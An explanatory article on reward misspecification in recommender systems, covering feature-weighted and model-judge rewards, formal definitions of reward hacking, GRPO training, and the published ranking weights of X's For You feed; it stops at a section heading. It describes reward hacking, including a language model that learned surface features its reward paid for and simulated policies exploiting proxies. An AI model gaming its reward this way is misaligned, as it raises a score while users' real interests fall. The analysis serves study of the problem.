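# Reward misspecification in recommender systems: rewards built from extracted features and language model judgements

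## What is a reward in a recommender, and when is it misspecified?

A recommender is a system that chooses which items to show a person, such as posts in a social feed, films on a streaming service, or products in an online shop. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, usually a trained model. Many recommenders learn from experience by showing items, recording what people do, and adjusting the policy to make the better choices more often. To adjust the policy, they need a number for how good each recommendation was, called the reward.

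The intended objective of a recommender, U, is what its designers want it to achieve, such as people finding their time on the service well spent. Logs do not record U, so the system computes a proxy reward, R, instead. Reward misspecification is a difference between R and U that can change which policy looks best. It matters because training a recommender on R tends to increase R, whether or not U also increases.

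### From candidate items to a training update

A video app may have millions of clips, too many to examine one by one each time a person opens it. Large systems therefore work in stages, which Raja, Vats and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models*. The first stage, candidate generation, represents the person and every clip as lists of numbers and keeps the clips whose numbers are close to the person's. A slower, more precise model then scores each remaining clip, often by predicting several outcomes at once, such as a click, the viewing time and further engagement. The system sorts the clips by score, and a final stage moves near-duplicates down and fresh material up. The app displays the top of the list.

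The person watches one clip to the end, likes it, skips two others and closes the app. The service logs all of this and computes R for each clip it displayed. A training run then changes the model's parameters so that clips with a high R rank higher in similar circumstances. This slightly changes the next list and the logs it produces. Over many rounds, the policy's behaviour can become very different from the behaviour on which anyone checked that R was sensible.

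### Two ways to build R

The older way is a weighted sum:

R = w1·f1 + ... + wn·fn

Each f is a feature, a measured or model-extracted property of an item, a user or an interaction, and each w is a weight that the designers choose or tune. An invented example has two features, the predicted chance that the person finishes a clip (weight 1) and the predicted chance of a like (weight 5). Clip A has chances of 0.6 and 0.10, so R is 1.1. Clip B has 0.8 and 0.02, so R is 0.9, and A ranks first. If the designers cut the weight on likes to 1, the scores become 0.70 and 0.82, and B ranks first. The weights reflect a judgement about what matters, and the reward can be misspecified if that judgement is wrong or if features are missing or badly measured.

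The other way is to hand the decision to a model:

R = J(user, item)

J may be a collaborative-filtering model, which predicts how well an item suits a user from many users' past interactions. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) freeze a trained model of this kind, give it a shopper's history and a product that the recommender has generated, and use its raw score as the reward. J may also be a language model judge, which developers prompt or train to score outputs. The two constructions overlap in practice, since a feature like "predicted chance of a like" is itself a model's output.

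Teams also use models like J for evaluation. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) points out that reward models in training and metrics in evaluation perform the same task, scoring how good content is. If a team uses one judge for both, it will not see the judge's mistakes in its results, because the same mistakes raise both the training reward and the test score.

### Why recommendation is a hard case

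When a language model trains on mathematics problems, a program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one, but a recommender has no correct answer to compare against. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which discusses rewards for YouTube, contrasts recommendation with robotics and simulation, where feedback is immediate. User satisfaction shows only in delayed, noisy and sparse behaviour over days or weeks. For example, someone who stops using an app in March may have tired of it in January, or may have stopped because they changed jobs.

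Satisfaction also depends on the user. A three-hour documentary can be a good suggestion for one viewer and a waste of time for another, so judging the item alone reveals little about whether to recommend it. People also disagree about what should count as evidence of what a user wants. Finally, the service records responses only to the items it displayed, so its data don't show how the user would have responded to a different list.

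The YouTube team splits the problem into two levels. At the lower level, a ranking model trains on an engineered proxy reward that combines engagement and other user signals. At the upper level, engineers or automated agents search for the reward definition, model architecture and training settings that do best on "north star" metrics, the long-term measures the company cares about, which they can measure only in live experiments. The team acknowledges that nothing guarantees a link between the levels, so a model can improve on a poorly defined reward while making users less satisfied. The north star metrics are closer to U than R is, but they are also measurements, not U itself.

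### A wrong reward, a hacked reward and a policy that failed to learn

When a recommender disappoints, people often reach for "reward hacking" as the explanation. It is one of several, and the remedies differ.

Misspecification is a mismatch between R and U, so it can exist before any training begins. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, say it occurs wherever the proxy fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference. Comparing order makes sense because doubling every reward changes no ranking, but the order must match for policies as well as for single items. Suppose three videos have a U of 0, 1 and 10, and an R of 0, 9 and 10, so that both measures put them in the same order. A policy that always shows the middle video averages 1 on U and 9 on R, while one that tosses a coin between the worst and the best averages 5 on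 both. The coin-tossing policy therefore ranks higher on U but lower on R. The rankings differ because a policy's value is an average, which depends on the size of the gaps between videos as well as their order.

Reward hacking occurs when optimisation raises R while lowering U. It requires no intent from the model. It is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Early results can be misleading because R and U typically rise together at first, and U collapses later while R keeps climbing. Misspecification does not always lead to reward hacking, since the flaw in R may concern items that the policy never recommends, or training may stop before U starts to fall.

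A policy can also fail to optimise a good reward. The model may be too small, the data too thin, or the training run may settle on a mediocre solution, which happens often in reinforcement learning. In these cases, R stays low. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reward hacking separately from faults such as simulator bugs, and advises developers to log real task metrics apart from the training reward. Without those metrics, a hacked run looks like a success. Distinguishing reward hacking from a failure to learn matters because more training, a sensible response to a policy that has not learned, makes a hacked policy worse.

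### Two formal definitions

Write U(π) and R(π) for the average intended objective and the average proxy reward that a policy π achieves. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call U and R a hackable pair, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

R(π) < R(π′) and U(π) > U(π′).

This means that a change of policy can raise the score on the proxy, R, while lowering it on the true objective, U. The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If R counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no change of policy has this effect. If R counts only the attic, switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning the attic alone raises R from 0 to 1 and lowers U from 2 to 1.

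Almost no proxy passes this test. If the policies include all randomised ones, the only proxies that pass are constant rewards, from which nothing can be learned, and rewards that rank every policy exactly as U does. The proof is short when a policy may choose at random between two plans at the start. If U and R never conflict and neither is constant, then some policy is best on both and some policy is worst on both. Randomising between these two in varying proportions gives a range of mixtures, and any other policy matches one of them on U and one on R. If these are different mixtures, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one measure and loses to it on the other, which contradicts the assumption that U and R never conflict. So each policy must match a single mixture on both measures, which means that U and R rank all policies alike.

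The result is more favourable for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of the theorem, under which, if the policies differ in enough ways, there is always an informative proxy that ranks them differently from U but never reverses U's ordering of any two. This suggests that a recommender's flawed R could be safe for choosing among four finished models but unsafe as a training target, because training searches a continuous range of policies.

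The definition leaves out how likely training is to find the bad policy, and how bad that policy is. It is also symmetric, so it counts harmless cases in which some obscure behaviour would score low on R and high on U. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is "arguably too strict" and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. It also does not distinguish a reasonable proxy from an absurd one, so setting R to minus U gives a hackable pair, though nobody would call the result hacking.

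Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, repair this by bringing in a base policy, π_base, which stands for ordinary behaviour before optimisation. R qualifies as a proxy only if it correlates with U on what the base policy does. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π, optimised for R, ends up below the base policy on the true objective:

corr(R, U) > 0 under π_base, and U(π) < U(π_base).

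One of their tests uses a traffic simulator, where R is average speed and U is negative total commuting time. Under normal driving, U rises with R. Optimising for R led the controlled cars to block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them on the ramps stood still. U fell from about −2,280 to −57,380.

For a recommender, the natural base is the policy now live, or the model before training on R. Whether a policy counts as hacking depends on that choice, and a poor base sets a low bar. A policy that greatly improves U and later loses most of the gain does not count as hacking so long as it stays above the base. An average over all users can also hide a group for whom things got worse. Checking the correlation requires measurements of U, which recommender designers have few of. Even so, this definition is closer to what an engineer would want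 to know, which is whether users would have been better off without the optimisation.

### How training applies the reward

Recommenders built on language models are usually trained in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the item each user chose next from that user's history. In reinforcement learning, the model proposes items, the reward function R scores them, and the update makes high-scoring proposals more likely. *MiniOneRec* (Kong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), an open-source recommender trained on Amazon shopping data, follows this sequence.

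For the reinforcement step they use group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The policy produces a group of G outputs for the same prompt, here the same user history, and GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

A_i is the advantage of output i. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four suggestions earn rewards of 2, 4, 4 and 6, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Rewards of 102, 104, 104 and 106 would give the same advantages, because only differences within the group matter. The least bad of sixteen poor suggestions therefore still becomes more likely. When the rewards in a group are nearly equal, dividing by their standard deviation can give a tiny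 difference in R a large effect.

The simplest reward R is 1 for the item the user chose next and 0 for any other item. When every suggestion in a group misses, all the rewards are equal and the recommender learns nothing from that group. Using a model's score as the reward, such as a collaborative-filtering score, is appealing partly because it can rank some misses above others.

A KL penalty usually limits how far the policy can drift. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and training maximises

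average R − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is a reference model, normally the one that supervised fine-tuning produced, and β sets the strength of the pull towards it. Practice varies a good deal. *DeepSeekMath* sets β at 0.04, Li and colleagues use 0.001 with groups of 16, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) drops the penalty.

The penalty does not correct R, but it keeps the policy near the region where R was roughly right, which can be enough. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a chatbot on a small reward model and treated a larger one as the truth. On the larger model, the chatbot scored 16.4 before this training, 9.2 after training without a penalty, and 16.8 after training with a well-tuned KL penalty. With a chi-squared penalty, which punishes large departures more steeply, it scored 16.9. Because the "truth" was another model's score, these results are better evidence for the mechanism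 than for any benefit to people.

Researchers commonly test a trained recommender by hiding each user's last recorded item and checking where the recommender ranks it. *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (Rendle, Krichene and colleagues, 2020) describes this procedure. HR@10, the hit ratio, is the share of users whose hidden item ranks in the top ten. NDCG@10, normalised discounted cumulative gain, also gives more credit for a higher position within the top ten. The credit is 1/log2(position + 1), which is 1 for first place, about 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth. Scores from different set-ups are rarely comparable, since Rendle and colleagues rank the hidden item against 100 random ones, while Li and colleagues rank it against a whole catalogue of several thousand. Both measures count only the item a person happened to choose next as correct, so an item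 the person would have liked better but never came across counts as a miss.

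## Why does a reward built from measured features drift from its purpose?

A reward built from features, R = w1·f1 + ... + wn·fn, can differ from the intended objective, U, in four ways. The sum may omit something that matters to U. A feature may measure the wrong thing. For example, a film service may treat finishing a film as a sign of enjoying it, but people also finish films because a friend chose them. The weights may be wrong even if the features are right, so that a reply counts for ten likes when it should count for two. Finally, a feature may correlate with U only in past data. Long comments may once have come mostly from interested readers, but if a feed starts to promote posts with long comments, authors will ask readers to write them, and length will stop indicating interest.

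These faults need different repairs. Wrong weights can be fixed by changing the numbers, but a wrong measure has to be replaced with a better one. Adding a missing feature requires data that the service may not collect. If a feature tracks the goal only on past data, no single repair is sure to last, because the relationship between the feature and the goal can change again whenever the policy changes.

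### Four posts and a missing feature

Suppose a feed scores posts by R = P(like) + 10·P(reply), where P is a predicted probability. The social network X has published a ranking formula of this general type. The value the designers intend is U = R − 10·P(regret), where regret means the reader later wishes they had not seen the post. The numbers below are invented.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(regret) | R | U |
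|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B, a joke | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| C, a provocation | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| D, a useful question | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 1.25 | 1.15 |

C and D tie for the highest R, though C has the lowest U of the four posts and D has the highest. They tie because R lacks a feature that differs between them. Both have the same chance of a like and the same chance of a reply, so any formula that uses only those two inputs gives them equal scores, whatever its weights. Cutting the weight on replies to zero moves C below A and B, but it moves D down too. A larger model or more data would make the predictions of likes and replies more accurate, but C and D would still tie.

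The harm from the tie depends on what people post. If provocations and useful questions are equally common, a feed that always shows a top-scoring post averages 0.45 on U, slightly better than always showing B. If three in four of these posts are provocations, the average is 0.10, which is worse than showing A. The same formula could therefore pass a test in a quiet month and fail during an election campaign. It also gives authors who want an audience a reason to write more provocations.

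If the designers add regret but give it a weight of 1 instead of 10, the reward no longer lacks a feature, but one of its weights is wrong. Posts A to D then score 0.29, 0.49, 1.10 and 1.24, so D wins but C still beats A and B. Any weight above about 6.8 puts all four posts in the right order, so the designers don't need to find the exact value.

A reward can slow training even when it scores the best output highest. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on policy gradient training, which adjusts a policy step by step towards outputs with higher rewards. One harmful error is giving a bad output a higher R than the best output. Another is giving a bad output an R between the policy's current average and the R of the best output, because training can stall near that bad output. With a weight of 1 on regret, C is an example of the second error. A policy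 that picks evenly among the four posts averages 0.78, while C scores 1.10 and D scores 1.24, so the policy could spend a long time showing provocations before it shifts to useful questions.

Even a small error in a weight can do a lot of damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses reward functions that give a small reward for a means as well as rewarding the end it serves. In its main example, reaching the end gives a large reward, M, but the agent must then wait a very long time before it can get more. Staying at the intermediate stage gives an average of M/20 per step, which adds up to more than M over that wait, so the policy that maximises average reward never moves on to the end. A recommender rewarded for browsing time could have the same problem. Someone who finds the recipe they wanted closes the app and cooks, so the recommender gets no reward until they return.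 A tiny reward for each minute of browsing could add up to more than the reward for finding the recipe.

### An earlier classification

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, divided misspecified rewards into three types. In misweighting, the proxy reward and the true reward include the same considerations but weight them differently. In ontological misspecification, they use different quantities to capture the same concept, such as average speed in place of commuting time. In scope misspecification, the proxy is measured over too small a domain. For example, a city that monitors speed only on motorways may push congestion onto local streets.

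Misweighting means the weights are wrong, while most ontological cases involve wrong measures. But Pan and colleagues also class as ontological a pandemic-control reward that omits political cost, where the fault is a missing feature. Scope errors are missing features too, since the reward has no term for the local streets. Separating missing features from wrong measures is more useful for a recommender team, because only a missing feature can be absent from everything the service logs.

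In the experiments behind the classification, Pan and colleagues tested nine misspecified rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game, varying the size of the policy model by two to four orders of magnitude. As the model grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the drop came abruptly at a certain size. In one traffic simulation, only the larger models learned to block the on-ramp, as the controlled cars did in the test by Laidlaw and colleagues. A team that checks a reward on a small ranking model and then trains a larger one could miss such a change.

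The true reward dropped in one of the four misweighting cases, three of the four ontological cases and the only scope case. Nine cases are too few to show that misweighting is the least harmful of the three types. In the Atari game, longer training on a misweighted reward lowered the true reward, although the summary of results lists that case as harmless.

The three types don't cover features that track the goal only on past data, but the experiments show signs of this fault. Reward hacking occurred even where the proxy and the true reward were strongly positively correlated, and the correlation was lower under the fully trained policies than under policies from early in training.

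### What happens to the attributes a reward leaves out

The four posts show how a missing feature affects one ranking. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) study its effect when optimisation continues for long enough. In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, such as the diversity of a feed or the well-being of its users. U and a cost both increase with every attribute. The cost has a fixed limit, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The reward R increases with some attributes and does not depend on the others. An optimiser changes the state gradually, staying within the cost limit, until R is as high as possible.

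The paper's example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. U is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents finite attention and screen space. R counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, so that U is 16. As the optimiser shifts resources towards the two rewarded attributes, U rises to its maximum of 20, when all four equal 5. But R can still increase, so the optimiser continues until the values are about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where U is 14.1. In the paper's simulation, U also rose, levelled off and fell, and every choice of two rewarded attributes ended in a loss.

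The first theorem is that if the process converges, every attribute left out of R ends at its minimum. If diversity, which R omits, were still above its minimum, reducing it slightly would free resources without changing R. Using them to increase revenue would raise R, so R would not yet be at its maximum.

The second theorem gives conditions under which ending at the floor is harmful. For every level u, the feasible states where U is at least u must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u. Then, however low u is, optimisation brings U down to u or below, provided that the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough. Compactness guarantees that one of the states where U is at least u has the highest R among them. From that state, the optimiser can lower an ignored attribute and raise a rewarded one,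 as long as the floor leaves room. R is then higher than at any state where U is at least u, so a process that maximises R must end at a state where U is below u.

### How far the model fits a real feed

The assumption of scarcity fits a feed well, since screen space and attention are limited. Other assumptions are doubtful:

- Optimisation in the model never stops and R never changes. Real training runs end, a KL penalty may hold the policy near its starting point, and engineers revise the reward.
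- The optimiser can push any attribute to its floor. A recommender can choose only among the posts that exist, and much of its users' well-being depends on their lives outside the app.
- R is unaffected by the attributes it ignores. In practice, unhappy users may leave, and then they stop liking and replying, so a reward that counts activity over months partly includes their well-being. A reward computed for each post does not.
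- The rewarded attributes are valuable in themselves, and the designers measure them exactly. A feed rewards predicted clicks and replies, which may have little value.

The first three differences make a real feed safer than the model, and the last makes it more dangerous. The theorems therefore show which way a feed is pushed, but they don't predict how far it will go.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that revising R can help. If the designers keep resetting it to the attributes that currently add most to U per unit of resources, and the optimiser moves slowly and wastes nothing, U rises at each step until those attributes no longer add clearly more than the rest. The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, replies that such strategies require designers to measure every attribute and its effect on U, and that designers who could do so would hardly need a proxy.

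Neth also raises two objections to the compactness condition. The first is that it is too weak to show that optimisation does harm, because the theorem applies only if the lower limit on the attributes is low enough. Suppose the utility is U = x + y, the reward is R = x, neither attribute can go below zero, and 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. Optimising R leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so U ≈ 4.25. This is a fall from U = 6 if the starting point is (3, 3), but a rise from U = 4 if it is (2, 2), even though the compactness condition holds in both cases.

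The other objection is that the condition is too strong, because it excludes any U with a lower limit, and a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. This is correct. It doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns unlimited losses, but it shows that unlimited loss is the wrong criterion, because a recommender's designers want to know whether users will end up worse off than they are now.

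As a replacement, Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. Some ignored attribute must be above its floor at the start, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor must be worse than the start. Optimisation drives all ignored attributes to their floors, so it then ends in a state worse than the start. The condition gives the right answer for both starting points above, but it is sufficient rather than necessary, as the recommender with starting values of 1, 1, 7 and 7 shows. With either diversity or well-being at zero and the other three attributes at about 5.8, U would be 17.3, above the starting value of 16, so Actual Balance fails. Optimising R still lowers U to 14.1, because it removes both diversity and well-being. A weaker condition covers this case by requiring only that every feasible state with all the ignored attributes at their floors be worse than the start.

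Either version comes close to assuming its conclusion, since checking it requires knowing how good the world would be with those attributes at their lowest levels. In practice, designers can use it to ask whether the service would be worse than it is today if everything the reward omits fell as low as it could.

### When a good predictor becomes a bad target

A reward can also contain the right information mixed with something irrelevant. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes this as

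r = α·q + (1 − α)·s

where q is the true acceptability of an output, s is a spurious feature that the reward also pays for, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the true part. The paper illustrates the effect of training with a model that can produce three outputs, where α is 0.6.

| Output | Initial probability | q | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
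| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the reward looks good. Output 1 beats output 2 on both q and r, output 3 is rare, and the correlation between q and r is about 0.88. Training with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Applying this formula at several strengths shows how the gain turns into a loss:

| β | Probability of output 3 | Average r | Average q |
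|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Approaching 0 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Moderate training mostly replaces output 2 with output 1, which is an improvement. Stronger training replaces output 1 with output 3, because output 3's reward is 0.02 higher. Average acceptability falls from 0.743 before training to 0.4 in the limit, while the average reward never falls. A check on the original outputs would have given little warning, since output 3 made up only 2% of them.

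The four posts fit a similar formula. Since U = R − 10·P(regret), R = U + 10·P(regret). So among posts of equal true value, the feed gives the highest score to the one people are most likely to regret.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports training a language model for legal reasoning on a reward computed from surface features of its answers. The true part of the reward seems to have contributed almost nothing. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03. Every surface feature moved in the intended direction on 84 held-out cases, so the model had learned to produce the features that were rewarded. Because the true reward did not fall, this was wasted training and not reward hacking in the strict sense. Legal answers differ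 from recommendations, but this reward was built the same way as a recommender reward computed from extracted features.

Distribution shift occurs when the trained policy produces outputs unlike those on which anyone checked the reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that shift is only one source of error. A proxy can already be badly wrong about ordinary outputs, and optimisation then makes those outputs more common. The tie between C and D is an error of this kind, and a language model judge that favours long answers can make one too.

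Gans also concludes that if the right trade-off may change, it is often better to train models to predict the separate outcomes and combine the predictions afterwards. A feed that predicts likes, replies and regret separately can change the weight on regret without retraining the predictors. A policy trained on the combined reward has the old weights built into its behaviour, and heavy optimisation may have made posts that suit the new weights very rare. Combining predictions afterwards requires the service to generate and compare enough candidates when a user opens the app. Where that is too slow or costly, building the preference into training may work better.

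### Reading the reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose treating the reward that designers wrote as evidence about their goal. Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind and make sure that it works there. It is therefore good evidence about what they want in those situations and weaker evidence about what they want elsewhere. In the language of probability,

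P(U | R, training setting) ∝ P(R | U, training setting) · P(U).

The last term is a prior, the probability of each possible objective before anyone sees R. The term before it is high when optimising R in the training setting would produce behaviour that scores well on U. The result is a range of plausible objectives, and the system avoids actions that could turn out badly under some of them. The paper's experiments suggest that this can reduce harmful side effects and reward hacking.

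Suppose the designers chose their formula, R, while looking only at posts like A, B and D. All three have a regret of 0.01, so an objective that ignores regret ranks them the same way as one that gives it a weight of −10, and the choice of R is equally good evidence for both. When C appears, the first objective gives it a value of 1.25 and the second gives it −0.25. A cautious recommender that ranks each post by the lower of its two values correctly puts D first and C last.

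This works only because regret was among the features that the candidate objectives could use. Inverse reward design can correct for a measured feature that the designers forgot to include in the reward, but it cannot separate C from D if the system has no data that distinguish them.

The method has other demanding requirements. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), it needs the written reward, the set of rewards the designers chose from, the policy each of those rewards would produce, and a prior over objectives that makes the calculation feasible. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds a model of the environment where the system will operate. For a feed, finding the policies could mean training or simulating a recommender for every alternative set of weights. The method also assumes that the designers chose R because it served U in the training setting.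 If they chose the weights to raise revenue or to settle a dispute between two teams, the inference starts from a false premise.

The survey also describes asking users about the situations where the inferred objective is most uncertain. For a feed, this might mean asking readers how they felt about posts like C. A more recent method, in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), is meant to weaken training updates where the reward is likely to be wrong. This method also depends on suitable inputs: if its uncertainty estimate uses only likes and replies, it discounts C and D equally.

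### A test with the wrong features

In *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a system infers a reward from poorly chosen features. They used a simulated building with eight temperature zones. In bilevel reinforcement learning, one agent, the leader, sets the conditions in which another, the follower, learns. Here the leader chose the insulation and airflow, and the follower ran the heating and cooling. The leader was not given the follower's reward and had to infer it from the follower's behaviour as a weighted sum of features.

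The table gives the leader's average return, where values closer to zero are better.

| Features used for the inference | Leader's return |
|---|---|
| Correct features | −129.6 |
| Basis mismatch: the true reward has interactions between zones, the inferred one has none | −128.4 to −129.5 |
| Restricted updates: the three largest temperature weights fixed at their true values | −141.4 |
| Three weights on features that barely varied, fixed at wrong values | −129.9 |
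| Two redundant features added | −131.8 |
| Five redundant features added | −130.9 |
| No account taken of the follower's response | −153.2 |

Most of the errors lowered the return only slightly. The largest drop came from fixing three weights at their correct values, which restricted what the method could update but introduced no error into the features. The return is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the inferred reward. A comparison version that used the follower's true reward also supports this, as it did worse, with returns between −171.4 and −155.8 in the basis-mismatch test. Kusaka and colleagues attribute its failure to instability in the calculation, which their own method smooths out. Each result averages only a few runs (the paper gives both three and five).

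The experiment shows that one algorithm tolerates some kinds of wrong features in a building with known physics. It does not show that a recommender can safely optimise a misspecified reward, because the leader used the inferred reward only to anticipate the follower, and its own objective was correct throughout. The errors in the three weights are harmless because a weight hardly matters while its feature barely varies. Regret barely varies among posts A, B and D, so a wrong weight on it does no harm until posts like C become common.

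## What does the ranking formula of a live social feed reward?

The For You feed is the default view on X (formerly Twitter). It mixes posts from accounts a person follows with posts from accounts they don't, and ranks them by a formula like the one in the four-post example. It can also use labels from Grok, X's language model, so one score may combine predicted actions with a model's judgement. X has published much of the code, so the feed's reward is the best documented of any large social feed.

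The code sits in two repositories, and figures from one do not describe the other.

| Release | Repository | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | twitter/the-algorithm | First public version of the ranking code |
| September 2025 | twitter/the-algorithm | Grok labels added, ranking weights left at a default of 0.0 |
| January 2026 | xai-org/x-algorithm | A rewritten system |
| May 2026 | xai-org/x-algorithm | A small trained model that outsiders can run |
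| August 2026 | xai-org/x-algorithm | Values for the ranking weights |

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the older repository as it stood after the September 2025 update. X announced the newer one on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). *What's missing* (2026), an inventory of the newer code, dates its copy of the weights to 12 August and the release to 13 August.

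### Predictions multiplied by weights

A model called Phoenix takes a person's recent activity and a candidate post, and predicts how likely the person is to take each of a list of actions. In its notes to the May release, X (2026) lists fifteen, from liking, replying and reposting to muting the author and reporting the post. The score is

Score = Σ weight_i × P(action_i)

with positive weights on actions X wants more of and negative weights on unwanted reactions. The notes also announce that X has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature". That describes what goes into Phoenix. People at X still choose which predictions count and by how much.

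The weights below come from two readings of the August release. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* walks through the code, and Hutchinson (2026) summarises a Business Insider article in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*. The two readings agree where they overlap.

| Predicted action | Weight | Compared with a like |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 40 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 | 10 |
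| Following the author | 4 | 8 |
| Reposting | 1 | 2 |
| Liking | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −468 |

Three of the four posts from the earlier example show how the formula behaves. They have the same invented chances of a like and a reply, plus an invented chance of a report. The provocation appears twice because the predictions depend on the viewer.

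| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.13 |
| Useful question | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.0001 | 0.60 |
| Provocation, to a viewer who reports such posts | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.0030 | −0.08 |
| Provocation, to a viewer who argues with them | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.0001 | 0.60 |

The negative weight improves on a formula that counts only likes and replies. A predicted report rate of about 1 in 470 is enough to rank the provocation below the photo. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the high weight on negative feedback in the 2023 formula because it lets people teach the feed what they don't want.

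It works only for people who use the buttons. If someone argues with a stranger for ten minutes and then wishes they hadn't, the log contains a reply but no report. For that person, the provocation again scores the same as the useful question, and viewing time may raise its score further. If Phoenix predicts that someone will spend an extra minute on a post, the post gains 0.24, as much as it would from a 48% chance of a like.

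### What the weights do and don't mean

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula uses the chance that a particular viewer will report a post, not a count of likes or reports. Reports from a hundred strangers therefore don't subtract anything directly, although they may affect later training or a separate safety system. After the August release, people on X divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

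According to the walk-through, one reason given in the code for a high weight is that the action is rare. So the weight of 20 on copying a link, forty times the weight on a like, doesn't mean that X values a copied link forty times as much. If the chance of copying a link is 1 in 1,000, that term adds 0.02 to the score, while a 10% chance of a like adds 0.05.

The order of posts depends on how much each term in the formula varies between candidates. Suppose that in one person's feed the predicted chance of a like ranges from 0.02 to 0.22, and the chance of a reply from 0.005 to 0.05. Once weighted, likes can change a post's score by up to 0.10 and replies by up to 0.225, so replies affect the order more than likes, even though this person likes posts far more often. We therefore need both the weights and the distribution of predictions to work out what the formula rewards, but the published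 configuration contains only the weights.

X also keeps changing the weights. Between August and about the start of December, the penalty for "not interested", the button for declining a post, reportedly grew from 43.2 to 55.72, while the weight on a like reportedly rose from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty therefore fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to about 79, even though its own weight rose.

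### Adjustments after the sum

Phoenix scores each post without reference to the other candidates. This keeps scores stable and lets X reuse them when someone refreshes the feed, but it also means that no weight in the sum can reward variety. X deals with variety and several other matters afterwards. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives the steps in order:

1. Posts with a negative total move into a narrow band just above zero and keep their order within it.
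2. One little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can rise to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place.
3. Further posts by the same author count for less. The first keeps its full score, the second 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a minimum of 25%.
4. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. So do replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow.
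5. A final step balances score against similarity among roughly the top 150 posts, with a setting of 0.65 where 1 would mean score alone.

The order matters because applying the 75% rule first would raise the scores of the worst posts from strangers. Multiplying a negative score by 0.75 brings it closer to zero.

These discounts are small compared with the weights. A useful question from a stranger drops from 0.60 to 0.45, which is still more than three times the score of a holiday photo from a followed account. The same is true of a provocation shown to someone who will argue with it.

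### What a reply stands for

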